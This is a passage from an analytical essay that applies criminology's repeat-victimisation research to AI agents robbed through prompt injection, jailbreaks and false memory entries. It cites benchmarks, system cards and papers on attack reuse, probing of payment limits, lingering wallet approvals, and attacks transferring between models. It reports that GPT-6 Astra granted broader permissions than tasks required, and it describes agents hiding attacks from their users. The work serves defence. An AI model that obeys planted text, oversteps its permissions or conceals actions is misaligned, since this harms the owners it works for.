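Of the 17,026 defacers who hit a domain that was already in the data, 1% committed 57.8% of the repeat attacks. They mostly hit sites that someone else had already defaced. Moneva and colleagues suggest that weaknesses in these sites stayed open to anyone, which is the flag explanation for repeat attacks.

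Other evidence suggests that lasting features matter online. GlobalSpec's *Factors for predicting cyberattacks* describes a study in which US Army researchers used a security provider's records to predict the number of successful attacks on its clients. The data included the layout of each client's network, its internet traffic and its staff's breaches of security policy. Some of these may just reflect the network's size, because a larger network has more to attack.

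### Victim lists and recovery scams

Fraudsters can depend on repeat victims far more than defacers do. In *Using Scammers' Data*, Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2025) analysed the records of four mail-fraud enterprises that operated over almost 20 years. They found that 62% of victims were repeat victims, meaning they responded to more than one mailing. The 8.8% classed as "chronic" victims responded more than 20 times and lost $1,771 on average. That is at most about $84 per response, which many people would not bother to report.

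Unlike police data, the offenders' own records include victims who never told anyone. But they cover only four enterprises, which may have been unusually large or persistent. A response rate also depends on how many letters each person received. If the enterprises sent most of their letters to people who had already paid, a high repeat rate partly reflects whom the offenders chose to write to. This is still repeat targeting, but the rate doesn't measure how much more likely a past victim is to pay than someone else who receives the same letter.

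Farrell and Pease write that fraudsters have always sought out existing victims as easy prey. Fraudsters can buy lists of the names and contact details of people who have paid a fraudster before. A list may also include how much each person paid and which story they believed. Suppose a scam earns $50 from each person who falls for it, and 2% of strangers fall for it but 20% of the people on a list do. Contacting 1,000 strangers earns $1,000, and contacting 1,000 people on the list earns $10,000. The buyer therefore earns more than by contacting strangers if the list costs less than $9,000.

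Such a list makes it harder to tell flag from boost. The people on it may always have been trusting, which is a lasting trait. But the buyer knows this only because they have paid before, so the first fraud leads to the second, which makes it boost even though the second offender is a stranger. A study that looks for boost only when the same offender or nickname returns will miss these cases.

In a recovery scam, a fraudster contacts someone who has already lost money and offers to get it back for a fee. The fraudster may pose as a lawyer, a police officer or a specialist in tracing cryptocurrency. Knowing the date and amount of the loss makes the story convincing, because the victim assumes that only an investigator would have those details. The fraudster may be the original thief or may have bought the information.

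Recovery scams are a clear example of boost, because the offer makes sense only to someone who has lost money. The first loss gives the victim a new reason to pay, whether or not the victim was especially trusting before. Crypto theft suits these scams because victims usually have no bank to ask for a refund. If an agent's crypto were stolen, the scam would target the agent's owner, who could lose money a second time even after shutting the agent down.

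### Copied software

Near repeats, like the burglaries of identical petrol stations, are much easier with software, because thousands of sites may run the same code. Moneva and colleagues give the example of attackers exploiting known weaknesses in WordPress, a popular program for building websites. In their data, 76% of defacements were "mass" attacks, which hit several websites within a short time.

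By their figures, about 9% of single attacks hit a domain already in the data, compared with less than 5% of mass attacks. Sites that a defacer picks individually thus seem more likely to be hit again than sites caught in an automated sweep. Sweeps may do more damage in total, but most of their victims are new.

Copied code in smart contracts can lead directly to lost money. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out according to fixed rules. The code is often public, and developers of a new lending service may copy the code of an established one, including any flaws.

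Suppose a popular lending contract miscalculates the value of deposits when a pool of money is nearly empty. Its developers notice and make sure their own pools are never empty. Thirty smaller services have copied the code, and some of their operators don't hear about the problem. When a thief drains one of these services, the blockchain keeps a public record of the transactions. Other thieves can study that record, without contacting the first thief, and search for the same code elsewhere.

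If thieves rob 12 of the 30 services once each, concentration is exactly 1 and there are no repeat victims. But if the later thieves all learned from the first theft, the other 11 thefts are near repeats. Someone who looked only for second losses at the same service would conclude that the thefts were unrelated. In a self-exciting model, each theft would have to raise the theft rate at every service with the same code, including the one robbed.

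One of the 12 might also become a repeat victim. Suppose the service closes the pool that lost the money but doesn't fix the calculation. A year later it opens a new pool, which is nearly empty at first, and another thief drains it in the same way. This is partly flag, because the flaw existed before either theft, but the first theft also showed others how to exploit it. The delay is longer than that of a burglar who returns within weeks, because the second thief had to wait for the service to open another nearly empty pool.

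Repairs can also be slow. Many smart contracts are designed to be unchangeable after launch, so the operator of a flawed one may have to persuade all its users to move their money to a new contract. Rewriting an AI agent's instructions would not repair a contract the agent uses.

### What holds online and what does not

Crime is concentrated on some victims online too, although no single number describes how strongly. Fewer than 4% of victims in Correia's police data were repeat victims, compared with 62% in the mail fraudsters' records, probably mainly because the police and the fraudsters counted different things. There is also good evidence that victims tend to suffer the same type of crime again, and that a few prolific offenders commit much of the crime. Those offenders may be even more dominant when a program carries out the attacks.

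The evidence that repeats come quickly is reasonable but weaker than for burglary. It rests mostly on old network data and on reports whose dates may reflect when victims contacted the police more than when they lost money. Zone-H data can't be used to test this because of the site's one-year rule.

The finding that the same offender commits most repeat attacks does not clearly hold here. Whether it does probably depends on how much money or time each attempt takes. A mail fraudster pays for printing and postage, and a recovery scammer may spend hours on the phone, so both benefit from choosing people who have paid before. Someone who runs an automated sweep has little reason to choose targets. If this is right, thieves who need a long, skilful conversation to deceive an agent are likely to return to the ones that paid, while those who can send the same text to every agent will find the weak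 ones again without remembering them.

Physical distance between targets matters much less online, but similarity still matters. Neighbouring houses share a street and often a design. Their closest online equivalents are targets that run the same code or appear on the same list, which can be on different continents.

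## What an attacker keeps after an agent has yielded

Someone who has tricked an AI agent out of money can have advantages in another attempt. They may have wording that works, some knowledge of the agent's limits and tools, and perhaps an approval that still allows payments. If the agent has persistent memory, it may also have stored false information during the first theft that misleads it later.

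### A form of words that works

Imagine that each attempt to talk a refund agent into a false refund has a 2% chance of success, independent of the other attempts. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ,

which is 64% for 50 attempts. The average number of attempts needed is 1/0.02 = 50. If the attacker then has a wording that works half the time, the next refund takes 2 attempts on average.

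After one attack has broken an agent, similar attacks can realistically be expected to work about half the time, at least against older models. In the Tensor Trust game, attacks from a family that had already broken an account broke it again 55% of the time if the owner had changed nothing.

A message that has worked once isn't always more likely than a new one to work again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can fail once and work the next time. If every possible wording works 2% of the time, one that succeeded was lucky and still has only a 2% chance of working again. If instead 4% of wordings work half the time and the rest never work, a new wording still has a 2% chance, but one that has worked before has a 50% chance.

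In general, if p is the chance that a particular wording works, and E is the average over all the wordings an attacker might try, then

chance that a successful wording works again = E[p²] / E[p].

This is 0.02 in the first case and 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 in the second. The attacker gains more from a success when wordings differ more in how well they work. In the flag model, similar arithmetic showed that a shop with one theft is at higher risk of theft than average. Here, though, the effect is a boost, because the attacker learns which wording works well and reuses it.

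A more reliable wording helps an attacker even if attempts cost nothing, because every failure gives the operator a chance to notice. If each failed attempt has a 2% chance of getting the attacker blocked, an attacker whose wording works 2% of the time has a 51% chance of getting a refund before being blocked. With a wording that works half the time, the chance rises to 98%.

Automated attackers may reduce this advantage by making new wordings easy to find. OpenAI has trained a program called GPT-Red to attack its own models. OpenAI reports that in a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Someone with a tool like this could use a new wording on each visit.

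### Whether attempts are independent

AI companies publish some of these success rates in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which tests new models with prompt injections it collected from public competitions. The injections are meant to cause harmful actions such as data theft and unauthorised payments.

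Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that an attacker succeeds 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with 10 and 1.0% with 15. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% after 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' results are not strictly comparable, because they used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are the immediate predecessors of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

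Neither card gives a figure for 100 attempts on this benchmark, but figures exist for older models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for 10 and 63% for 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen without safeguards, VentureBeat reports 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200. The table compares these and other results with the rates that independent attempts would produce.

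| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

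The gap in the last row may be due to rounding. Anthropic counted 5 successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be about 1.0%. Five successes are too few to settle the question for Fable 5.1.

For the older models, attempts were clearly not independent. The first few succeeded nearly as often as the formula predicts, but later ones added much less. The simplest explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, attacks would succeed in 4.7% of scenarios after one attempt, 34% after 10 and 63% after 100, which is almost exactly what the benchmark found. An attacker who has failed 100 times against such a target should probably give up. One who has succeeded knows that the target is among the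 weak ones.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers automated attempts to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, meaning to get them to give harmful help they would normally refuse. The attempts used 7,826 harmful requests. According to AI4I (2026), whose security lab develops the attack software, nearly all the confirmed successes came from attacks that rewrote the prompt after each refusal. When these attacks succeeded, they usually did so within one or two rewrites, and further rewrites helped little.

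The best evidence that successes repeat is Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1. Anthropic made 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios, using attacks developed beforehand against an older model. Of the 1,100 attempts, 29 succeeded, all within 10 scenarios. If the successes had fallen at random, they would have been spread over about 26 scenarios. These totals imply that, after one success, another attempt in the same scenario succeeded at least 21% of the time, compared with 2.6% overall.

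An attack that had worked once was at least eight times as likely as an average attack to work on another attempt. The test did not include an attacker who learned between attempts, but a real attacker would see which attack had worked and could concentrate on it. However, the test ran without Anthropic's safeguards against prompt injection, and no attack succeeded when Anthropic turned on its strongest set.

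### Knowledge of limits and tools

An attacker also learns about the agent's limits from a refund. If the agent can refund up to $50 without a human's approval, a request for $200 will go to an employee who might recognise the fraud. An attacker who has received $45 knows that $45 is safe to request, and can narrow down the limit with further requests. If the limit is somewhere between $0 and $512, six requests are enough to narrow it to an $8 range, provided each one tests the midpoint of the range that remains.

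The conversation may also reveal whether the agent checks delivery records, asks for a photograph of damaged goods or remembers previous claims. Refusals reveal some of this too, so an attacker can learn a good deal before stealing anything. An operator who counts only thefts will miss this part of the boost.

Tests of coding agents give a rough idea of how much an attacker might gain from practicing on a target. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker called Shade on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then runs it on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Against Claude Opus 5, the original version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. A new version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. The average number of attempts per success fell from 37 to 1.1.

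Some of this improvement must come from the more varied attacks, and we can't tell how much comes from knowing the scenarios. Anthropic also considers the test unusually favourable to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the deployment and they risk detection with each attempt. This reasoning is fair for strangers but applies less to someone who has already robbed the agent. Safeguards that inspect what the agent reads reduced the new version's success rate to 18.21%.

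### Permissions and approvals left in place

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to deceive the agent a second time. The owner of a crypto wallet can approve a smart contract to move a particular token out of the wallet, with or without a limit on the amount. The approval normally lasts until the owner revokes it or the contract uses it up. If an attacker gets an agent to approve a contract that the attacker controls, the contract can take tokens that arrive weeks later. Rewriting the agent's instructions or shutting the agent down does not cancel the approval.

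Agents that handle ordinary money can leave similar openings. A purchasing agent might save the attacker's address as a delivery address, or a customer service agent might mark an account as exempt from checks.

The owner may also have given the agent broad permissions before any attack. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could make the assistant read the user's email and documents. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, but critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because the assistant would then read this material silently. A setting like this is a lasting weakness, and so a flag, unless the attacker got someone to turn it on.

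An attacker who gets a lasting exemption from user approval removes a safeguard that can greatly reduce unauthorised transactions. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. A policy telling the model when to get the user's approval reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures measure the models' own mistakes, not thefts.

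An agent can also leave excessive permissions behind without an attacker's help. In simulations of its work inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra sometimes gave automated processes broader permissions than their tasks required. An attacker who finds such a permission during a first theft can use it again until someone removes it.

### False entries in memory

A false memory can cause further losses even if the attacker never returns. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks of this kind, describes the process with two equations. After session t, the agent's memory is

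Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ),

where τₜ is the record of what happened in the session and U is whatever the memory system does to store it. At the start of the next session, the agent retrieves

cₜ₊₁ = ρ(Mₜ, xₜ₊₁),

where xₜ₊₁ is the new task and ρ is the method for finding relevant memories. An attacker who gets false text into τₜ may therefore influence later sessions through Mₜ. In one of those sessions, an honest user could ask for an ordinary payment and the agent could send it to the attacker.

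Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, demonstrated this on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and use social media. They started with a simpler attack, in which they gave an agent a wallet and an account on X, then posted a reply asking it to send cryptocurrency. The agent did so, first on a test network and then with real money. They could stop this attack by marking text from X as untrusted data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it.

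The defence failed, however, if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. ElizaOS kept its history in a database shared between users and applications and regularly put that history back into the model's input. The agent accepted the malicious request when its history contained a similar transfer.

Patlan and colleagues then planted a false history by sending the agent a Discord message that contained invented earlier exchanges followed by a harmless question. The agent answered only the question but stored the whole message. When someone later asked on X for a transfer, the agent sent the cryptocurrency to the attacker's address. The transfer was on a test network, so nobody lost real money.

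The CrAIBench benchmark measures how often such attacks work. It has 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking a price and then placing an order, and 564 attacks on them. The tests covered four models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. For each attack, the same core text went either in material the agent read during the task or in its supposed memory of earlier tasks.

False memories worked more often than ordinary prompt injection against every model tested, even though the prompt injections had a persuasive introduction that named the user and the model, and the false memories had only a neutral one. Against Claude Sonnet 3.7, prompt injection almost never succeeded, while false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. Telling the model to be careful, or to ask for confirmation before a payment, helped much less against false memories than against prompt injection.

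CrAIBench inserts the false memory directly, so these rates don't account for the difficulty of getting the agent to store it and retrieve it at the right time. The models tested are also old. When Patlan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples of these attacks, the success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. But they measured this on 31 single-step tasks, which are simpler than most of the benchmark.

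More recent work also tests how to get the false memory stored. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), the attacker hid instructions in outside material that two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code, would read. On average, OpenClaw stored the instructions 73.7% of the time and Claude Code 66.9%. The later attack, which leaked private information, succeeded 55.5% of the time on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code. These success rates appear to count only cases where the agent had stored the instructions. If so, about 41% of attempts on OpenClaw and 55% of those on Claude Code succeeded at both steps.

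A warning in the agent's instructions made the agent much less likely to store the false memory, but gave little protection once the memory was stored. A shop that adds such a warning after a theft could therefore keep losing money because of a false memory its agent had already stored.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all be made to store invented facts about a user, which the assistants could use after the original malicious text was gone. *PerMIT* (2026) describes another attack, Trojan Hippo, in which a single untrusted tool result plants an instruction that does nothing until a later session. *MemPoison* (2026) finds that defences which check memories before storing them are much less effective against attacks subtler than an outright false entry.

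Storing less in memory would help, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents perform better on long tasks when they store and retrieve memories more freely, even though this also gives attackers more opportunities.

### How a theft can weaken the agent itself

A false memory can redirect an agent's payments without further action by the attacker, whereas a burglar who has broken a lock still has to return to the house to steal again. If an agent makes 20 payments before anyone finds the false memory, retrieves the memory for half of them and obeys it in 55% of those cases, the attacker receives 5.5 payments on average. This gives a follow-on rate of 5.5, far above the 0.6 in the earlier example of boost.

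A false memory may stay just as dangerous for months, until the operator deletes it or the memory system overwrites it. If it affects only one kind of payment, the losses will occur when those payments are made. An operator who expects repeats within days could easily miss a false memory about a quarterly invoice.

A theft may also make the next one easier without any planted instructions. If the agent records a false refund as a normal, approved transaction, it may treat that record as a reason to approve another. Patlan and colleagues saw this effect with the owner's genuine transfers. Nobody seems to have measured it with earlier thefts, but an agent that believed the false refund claim would have no obvious way to tell that theft from a genuine transfer. An agent with no persistent memory would not have this problem, though an attacker could still reuse wording that had worked.

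### When returning does not pay

An attacker has a reason to return if

q × A > c + r × F,

where q is the chance that the old method still works, A is the money available, c is the cost of trying, r is the chance of getting caught and F is what getting caught would cost. The target must also be more profitable than a new one, unless the attacker has time for both.

A thief who empties an agent's crypto wallet has no reason to return until the owner adds money, but can watch the balance on the public blockchain for free. A refund agent can be robbed repeatedly because it pays out of the shop's continuing income. A $50 limit on each refund reduces the loss from one theft but leaves money for the next. A thief can still take $500 by coming back ten times, so the shop also needs a limit on total refunds.

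Closing the route reduces q, but each advantage that the attacker has kept needs a different repair.

| What the attacker kept | What removes the advantage | What may leave it in place |
|---|---|---|
| A wording that works | Making the agent refuse that kind of request | Blocking the attacker's account |
| Knowledge of a payment limit | Changing the limit | Rewriting the refusal message |
| An approval or saved address | Revoking or deleting it | Replacing the model |
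| A false memory | Deleting the entry and anything derived from it | Blocking the message that planted it |

Replacing the model can make an attack wording that used to work useless. The new version of Shade, trained on earlier models, never succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But Anthropic's filters sent about 64% of requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts overall. An operator who upgrades may therefore still have some requests answered by an older model. A newer model can also be easier to attack. *The model regressed. The harness shipped* reports that attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 9.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, compared with 6.0% against Opus 4.7.

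OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks it already knows about, so those that become public or appear in competitions are likely to stop working first. If a thief quietly uses an unpublished one to take small refunds, it may keep working much longer, because neither the shop nor OpenAI knows it exists.

Tracing the attacker raises r, especially when the money went to a bank account in a real name. Tracing works less well against someone who can open a new shop account or crypto address in a few minutes. An arrest stops one person, but anyone else who has learned the wording can still use it, including on other agents that run the same model.

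## How an attack spreads to similar agents

A thief who finds wording that tricks one shop's refund agent can try it on other shops' agents without returning to the first. Burglars similarly move from one house to the next, and criminologists have measured how often they do.

### Burglaries of similar homes

In *Infectious Burglaries*, Townsley, Homel and Chaseling (2003) looked for near repeats in 34 months of police records from a high-crime area of Brisbane, Australia. They used methods that epidemiologists developed to find out whether a disease is contagious. They found near repeats mainly in suburbs where the houses looked alike.

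Their explanation is that burglars have favourites and go back to them when houses differ, but have little reason to prefer a house they have already burgled when all the houses are nearly identical. A uniform suburb should therefore have fewer repeat victims but more victims in total. Services with copied smart contracts resemble such a suburb, and forty shops that use the same ready-made refund agent may too.

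Johnson, Bernasco and colleagues (2007), in *Space–Time Patterns of Risk*, found near repeats in all ten of the areas they studied, in five countries. After a burglary, homes within 200 metres were at higher risk for at least two weeks. Earlier research had found that near repeats were more common in wealthy areas and repeats in poorer ones, possibly because wealthy owners quickly improve their security, leaving the neighbours' homes easier to burgle. If so, an operator who repairs an agent the day after a theft may send the thief to another shop with the same agent. But Johnson and colleagues mention another explanation, that burglars plan more carefully when they travel to wealthy areas.

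Physical closeness is only one kind of similarity. Pease places pairs of crimes on a scale, with two burglaries of the same house at one end. He puts two other examples near that end: a mugger robs one identical twin and then the other, thinking they are the same person, and a thief steals one Ford Cosworth and then another from a nearby car park. These are virtual repeats, like the burglaries of identical petrol stations. Pease leaves open which similarities matter to offenders.

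### What two deployments can share

Two deployments can share a base model, instructions, tools, a memory store or a payment service, and which of these matters depends on the attack. Wording that confuses a model may work on any agent that runs that model. A lie about a missing parcel may work on any agent that has no tool for checking deliveries. If two agents read the same memory store, one false entry can mislead both. A flaw in a payment service could affect agents that have nothing else in common.

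One way to combine these into a single distance is to give each part a weight v, and to add up the weights of the parts that differ:

d = Σ vₖ, over every part k that differs.

The weights can be estimated from tests. If an attack works half as often on a deployment with a different model, the model's weight is ln 2, or 0.69. If different instructions cut the attack's success rate to a third, their weight is ln 3, or 1.10. For a deployment that differs in both, the weights add up to 1.79, so the attack should succeed exp(−1.79), or one sixth, as often as on the original. This assumes that the two effects multiply, which makes the calculation convenient but has not been tested.

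### Attacks that work on more than one model

An attack transfers when it succeeds on a target other than the one it was found on. Most of the evidence on transfer concerns the base model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. The models acted as agents in 44 simulated deployments, and participants got them to break their rules more than 60,000 times.

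The organisers then took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. Models from the same company, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to have the same weaknesses. Some attacks also worked across companies. One template, which an attacker could reuse by swapping in a new harmful request, worked for 45% to 58% of the requests on three Google models, and for 33% on one model from Cohere and one from Meta.

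*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, smaller competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Participants hid their attacks in material the agent would read, and in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid it from its user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

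Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Switching models made little or no difference for these attacks, because when attacks on Claude and GPT models were rerun on the same model, at least half worked again, which is a similar rate. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker target, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

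One participant in the competition submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. However, participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, so they had partly selected for attacks that work across models. They could also read the agent's conversation before attacking, which a real thief usually can't.

Both competitions found that attacks on the most robust models transferred best. Part of this is arithmetic, as *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows. The study tested the same 630 combinations of a task and a planted text on six models, using copies of websites such as Amazon and Gmail. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a button or link that led to the attacker's site.

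GPT-5 was vulnerable to 80 of the attacks and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 128, and 72 attacks worked on both. Of the attacks that worked on GPT-5, 90% also worked on Claude, but only 56% of those that worked on Claude also worked on GPT-5. The percentages differ only because fewer attacks worked on GPT-5.

Comparing the overlap with chance is more informative. If the two models' failures had been unrelated, about 16 attacks (80 × 128 / 630) would have worked on both. The actual number is 4.4 times as high, and this ratio is the same whichever model the comparison starts from, as a measure of distance should be. But some of the overlap probably comes from the websites. Of GPT-5's 80 failures, 77 involved a button instead of a text link, and buttons also worked better on every other model.

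Attacks that a computer optimises for one model can work much less well on models from other families. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) surrounded an instruction with mostly meaningless text optimised against a small Qwen model. These attacks worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One version did somewhat better on Gemini 2.5 Flash, working 7.7% of the time.

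That version succeeded 47.5% of the time on the original model and 36.0% on one of the larger Qwen models, which gives a weight of about 0.3 for the change of model. The weight for the change to GPT-5 is more than 3. For the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition, the weight is close to zero whichever model the attacker tries next. The distance between two models therefore depends on the attack.

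The name of a model's family can also be a misleading guide to which attacks will work on it. *ThinkTrap* (2025) tests prompts that make a model reason almost endlessly, which wastes the provider's computing power. The prompts transferred poorly even between models in the same family, but well between models that developers had fine-tuned on the same data. These prompts don't steal money, so the result may not apply to attacks that do.

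### Tasks, instructions and other shared parts

The agent's task also affects whether an attack spreads, at least for robust models. Hofer and colleagues also had a language model write persuasive texts meant to work across many tasks. Against the small Qwen model, these texts worked almost as well on travel bookings, which weren't used to develop them. Against GPT-5, they worked 4.7% of the time overall but never on travel bookings.

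The texts that deceived GPT-5 looked like something the agent expected to read, such as payment details on a bill. Korgul and colleagues similarly found that attacks worked better when they mentioned the user's task. When the researchers changed at most 20% of the text to do this, the average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% for a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% for a food delivery task. The size of the effect is uncertain because agents were most vulnerable on these two tasks and each model faced only 35 attacks per task.

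A thief has a reason to concentrate on agents built from the same template, meaning the same ready-made instructions and tools, because a text written for one shop's refund process will fit the other shops' without changes.

There is less evidence on the effect of different instructions. In the Tensor Trust game, where each player wrote their own, attacks from a family that had broken one account worked about half as often on other players' accounts as on that one. This suggests a weight of about 0.7 for different instructions, though some of the gap must be because accounts that had already lost were weaker to begin with. No published study appears to have measured how much a shared memory store or payment service adds to the risk.

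Recent tests of new models don't fill this gap. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, in 85 scenarios, but warns that Shade was trained against Claude models. If another company's model resists Shade, it may be robust, or it may just be very different from those models.

### Shared mistakes

An agent that believes a lie about a missing parcel has made an ordinary mistake, so research on whether models make the same mistakes is relevant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% of the time.

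In a larger set of 349 models, the agreement was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. These results give some support to what *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) calls the "component sharing hypothesis", that systems built from the same parts tend to fail in the same cases.

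But accurate models agreed on wrong answers more than less accurate ones did, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) likewise finds that the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell in perfect step. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which would affect these correlations.

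If a shop switches to another company's model after a theft, the same lie may therefore also work on the new one. This is an inference from two studies that used quiz questions and forecasts, neither of which tested refund claims.

### Adding distance to the self-exciting model

In the self-exciting model described earlier, each theft raised the risk only for the deployment that had lost money. Reinhart gives a more general form in which an event also raises the rate elsewhere, by an amount that depends on distance as well as time. For agents, the rate of thefts from deployment i could be

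rateᵢ(t) = mᵢ + Σ a·exp(−dᵢⱼ)·exp(−b(t − tⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all earlier thefts j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between deployment i and the one robbed in theft j. For a second theft from the same deployment, the distance is zero and the formula is the same as before. Each deployment also has its own background rate mᵢ, which allows for lasting weaknesses.

Suppose a thief has robbed one of 50 refund agents. Another 39 use the same template as the robbed agent, and the wording used in that robbery works on 30% of them. The other 10 are unrelated, and the wording works on 3% of those. If the thief tries all 49, the expected number of successes is 39 × 0.3 = 11.7 among the similar agents and 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 among the unrelated ones. The success rate is ten times lower for unrelated agents, so on a logarithmic scale they are further from the robbed agent by ln 10, or about 2.3.

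These 12 thefts all count as follow-on thefts only if the first success led the thief to try the other agents. If each theft leads thieves to try one in twenty of the others, the follow-on rate is 12 × 0.05 = 0.6, and nearly all the follow-on thefts hit agents with the same template. If they try one in ten, the rate is 1.2. Each theft then causes more than one other on average, and the number of thefts keeps growing until operators repair the template or thieves run out of agents to try. A single thief with a list of 49 agents soon runs out, so sustained growth requires new thieves to learn the wording.

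*Statistical physics of crime* (D'Orsogna and Perc, 2014) reviews a related model of burglary. In the model, each burglary makes a house more attractive to burglars for a while, and part of this extra attractiveness spreads to neighbouring houses. When researchers simulated police stopping all burglary in the worst-affected places, the problem disappeared under some conditions but moved to neighbouring places under others. For agents, the neighbours would be the deployments that share the most parts with the repaired ones.

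### Testing whether similar thefts come close together

Records of real thefts could show whether attacks spread between similar agents. The usual method is the Knox test, which Knox first used in 1964 to study childhood leukaemia. It tests whether similar events happen close together in time more often than chance would explain. The date-shuffling test on crimes in Dorset was a version of it.

The first step is to list every pair of events. With n events there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 thefts form 435 pairs. Suppose that in 60 of these pairs both agents used the same template, and that in 87 pairs the thefts happened within a week of each other. If template and timing were unrelated, about

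60 × 87 / 435 = 12

pairs would be close in both ways. If the records contain 24 such pairs, the ratio is 2.

The ratio for burglary can be much lower. In Wirral, England, Johnson and colleagues counted 366 pairs of burglaries within 100 metres and two weeks of each other. When they shuffled the dates, the typical count was 296, which gives a ratio of 1.24. None of their 999 shuffles produced a count above 366, so the excess is very unlikely to be due to chance.

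Shuffling is necessary because the pairs are not independent. With 30 thefts, each theft belongs to 29 pairs, so a single busy week can dominate the result. Seven thefts in one week from agents with the same template form 21 pairs, which would be most of the 24. The result would then mainly reflect one thief's activity in that week, which is weak evidence that attacks usually spread.

Researchers should leave out pairs of thefts from the same deployment, as Johnson and colleagues did with homes, because these are ordinary repeats. They could also run the test separately for each shared part to see whether thefts cluster more by model, template or payment service. But running more tests will produce more results that look significant by chance. Johnson and colleagues examined 260 combinations of distance and time in each area, and about 13 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

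A high ratio also doesn't prove that thieves learned from earlier thefts, because shuffling the dates doesn't account for temporary changes in how easy agents are to rob. If a company releases a faulty update to a model, every agent that runs that model may be easier to rob for a week, and thefts from those agents will cluster even if the thieves don't know of one another.

### Attackers that try every agent at once

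A more basic objection is that automated attackers don't need to move from one agent to similar ones. Within minutes, a program can send the same message to every agent it can reach, and the weak ones will pay before the first shop notices its loss. Knowing who the past victims were would then not help predict the next ones.

The automated scanning of the OllamaDrama decoys and the mass defacement of websites provide some evidence for this view. Attacks that transfer between models make such sweeps more profitable.

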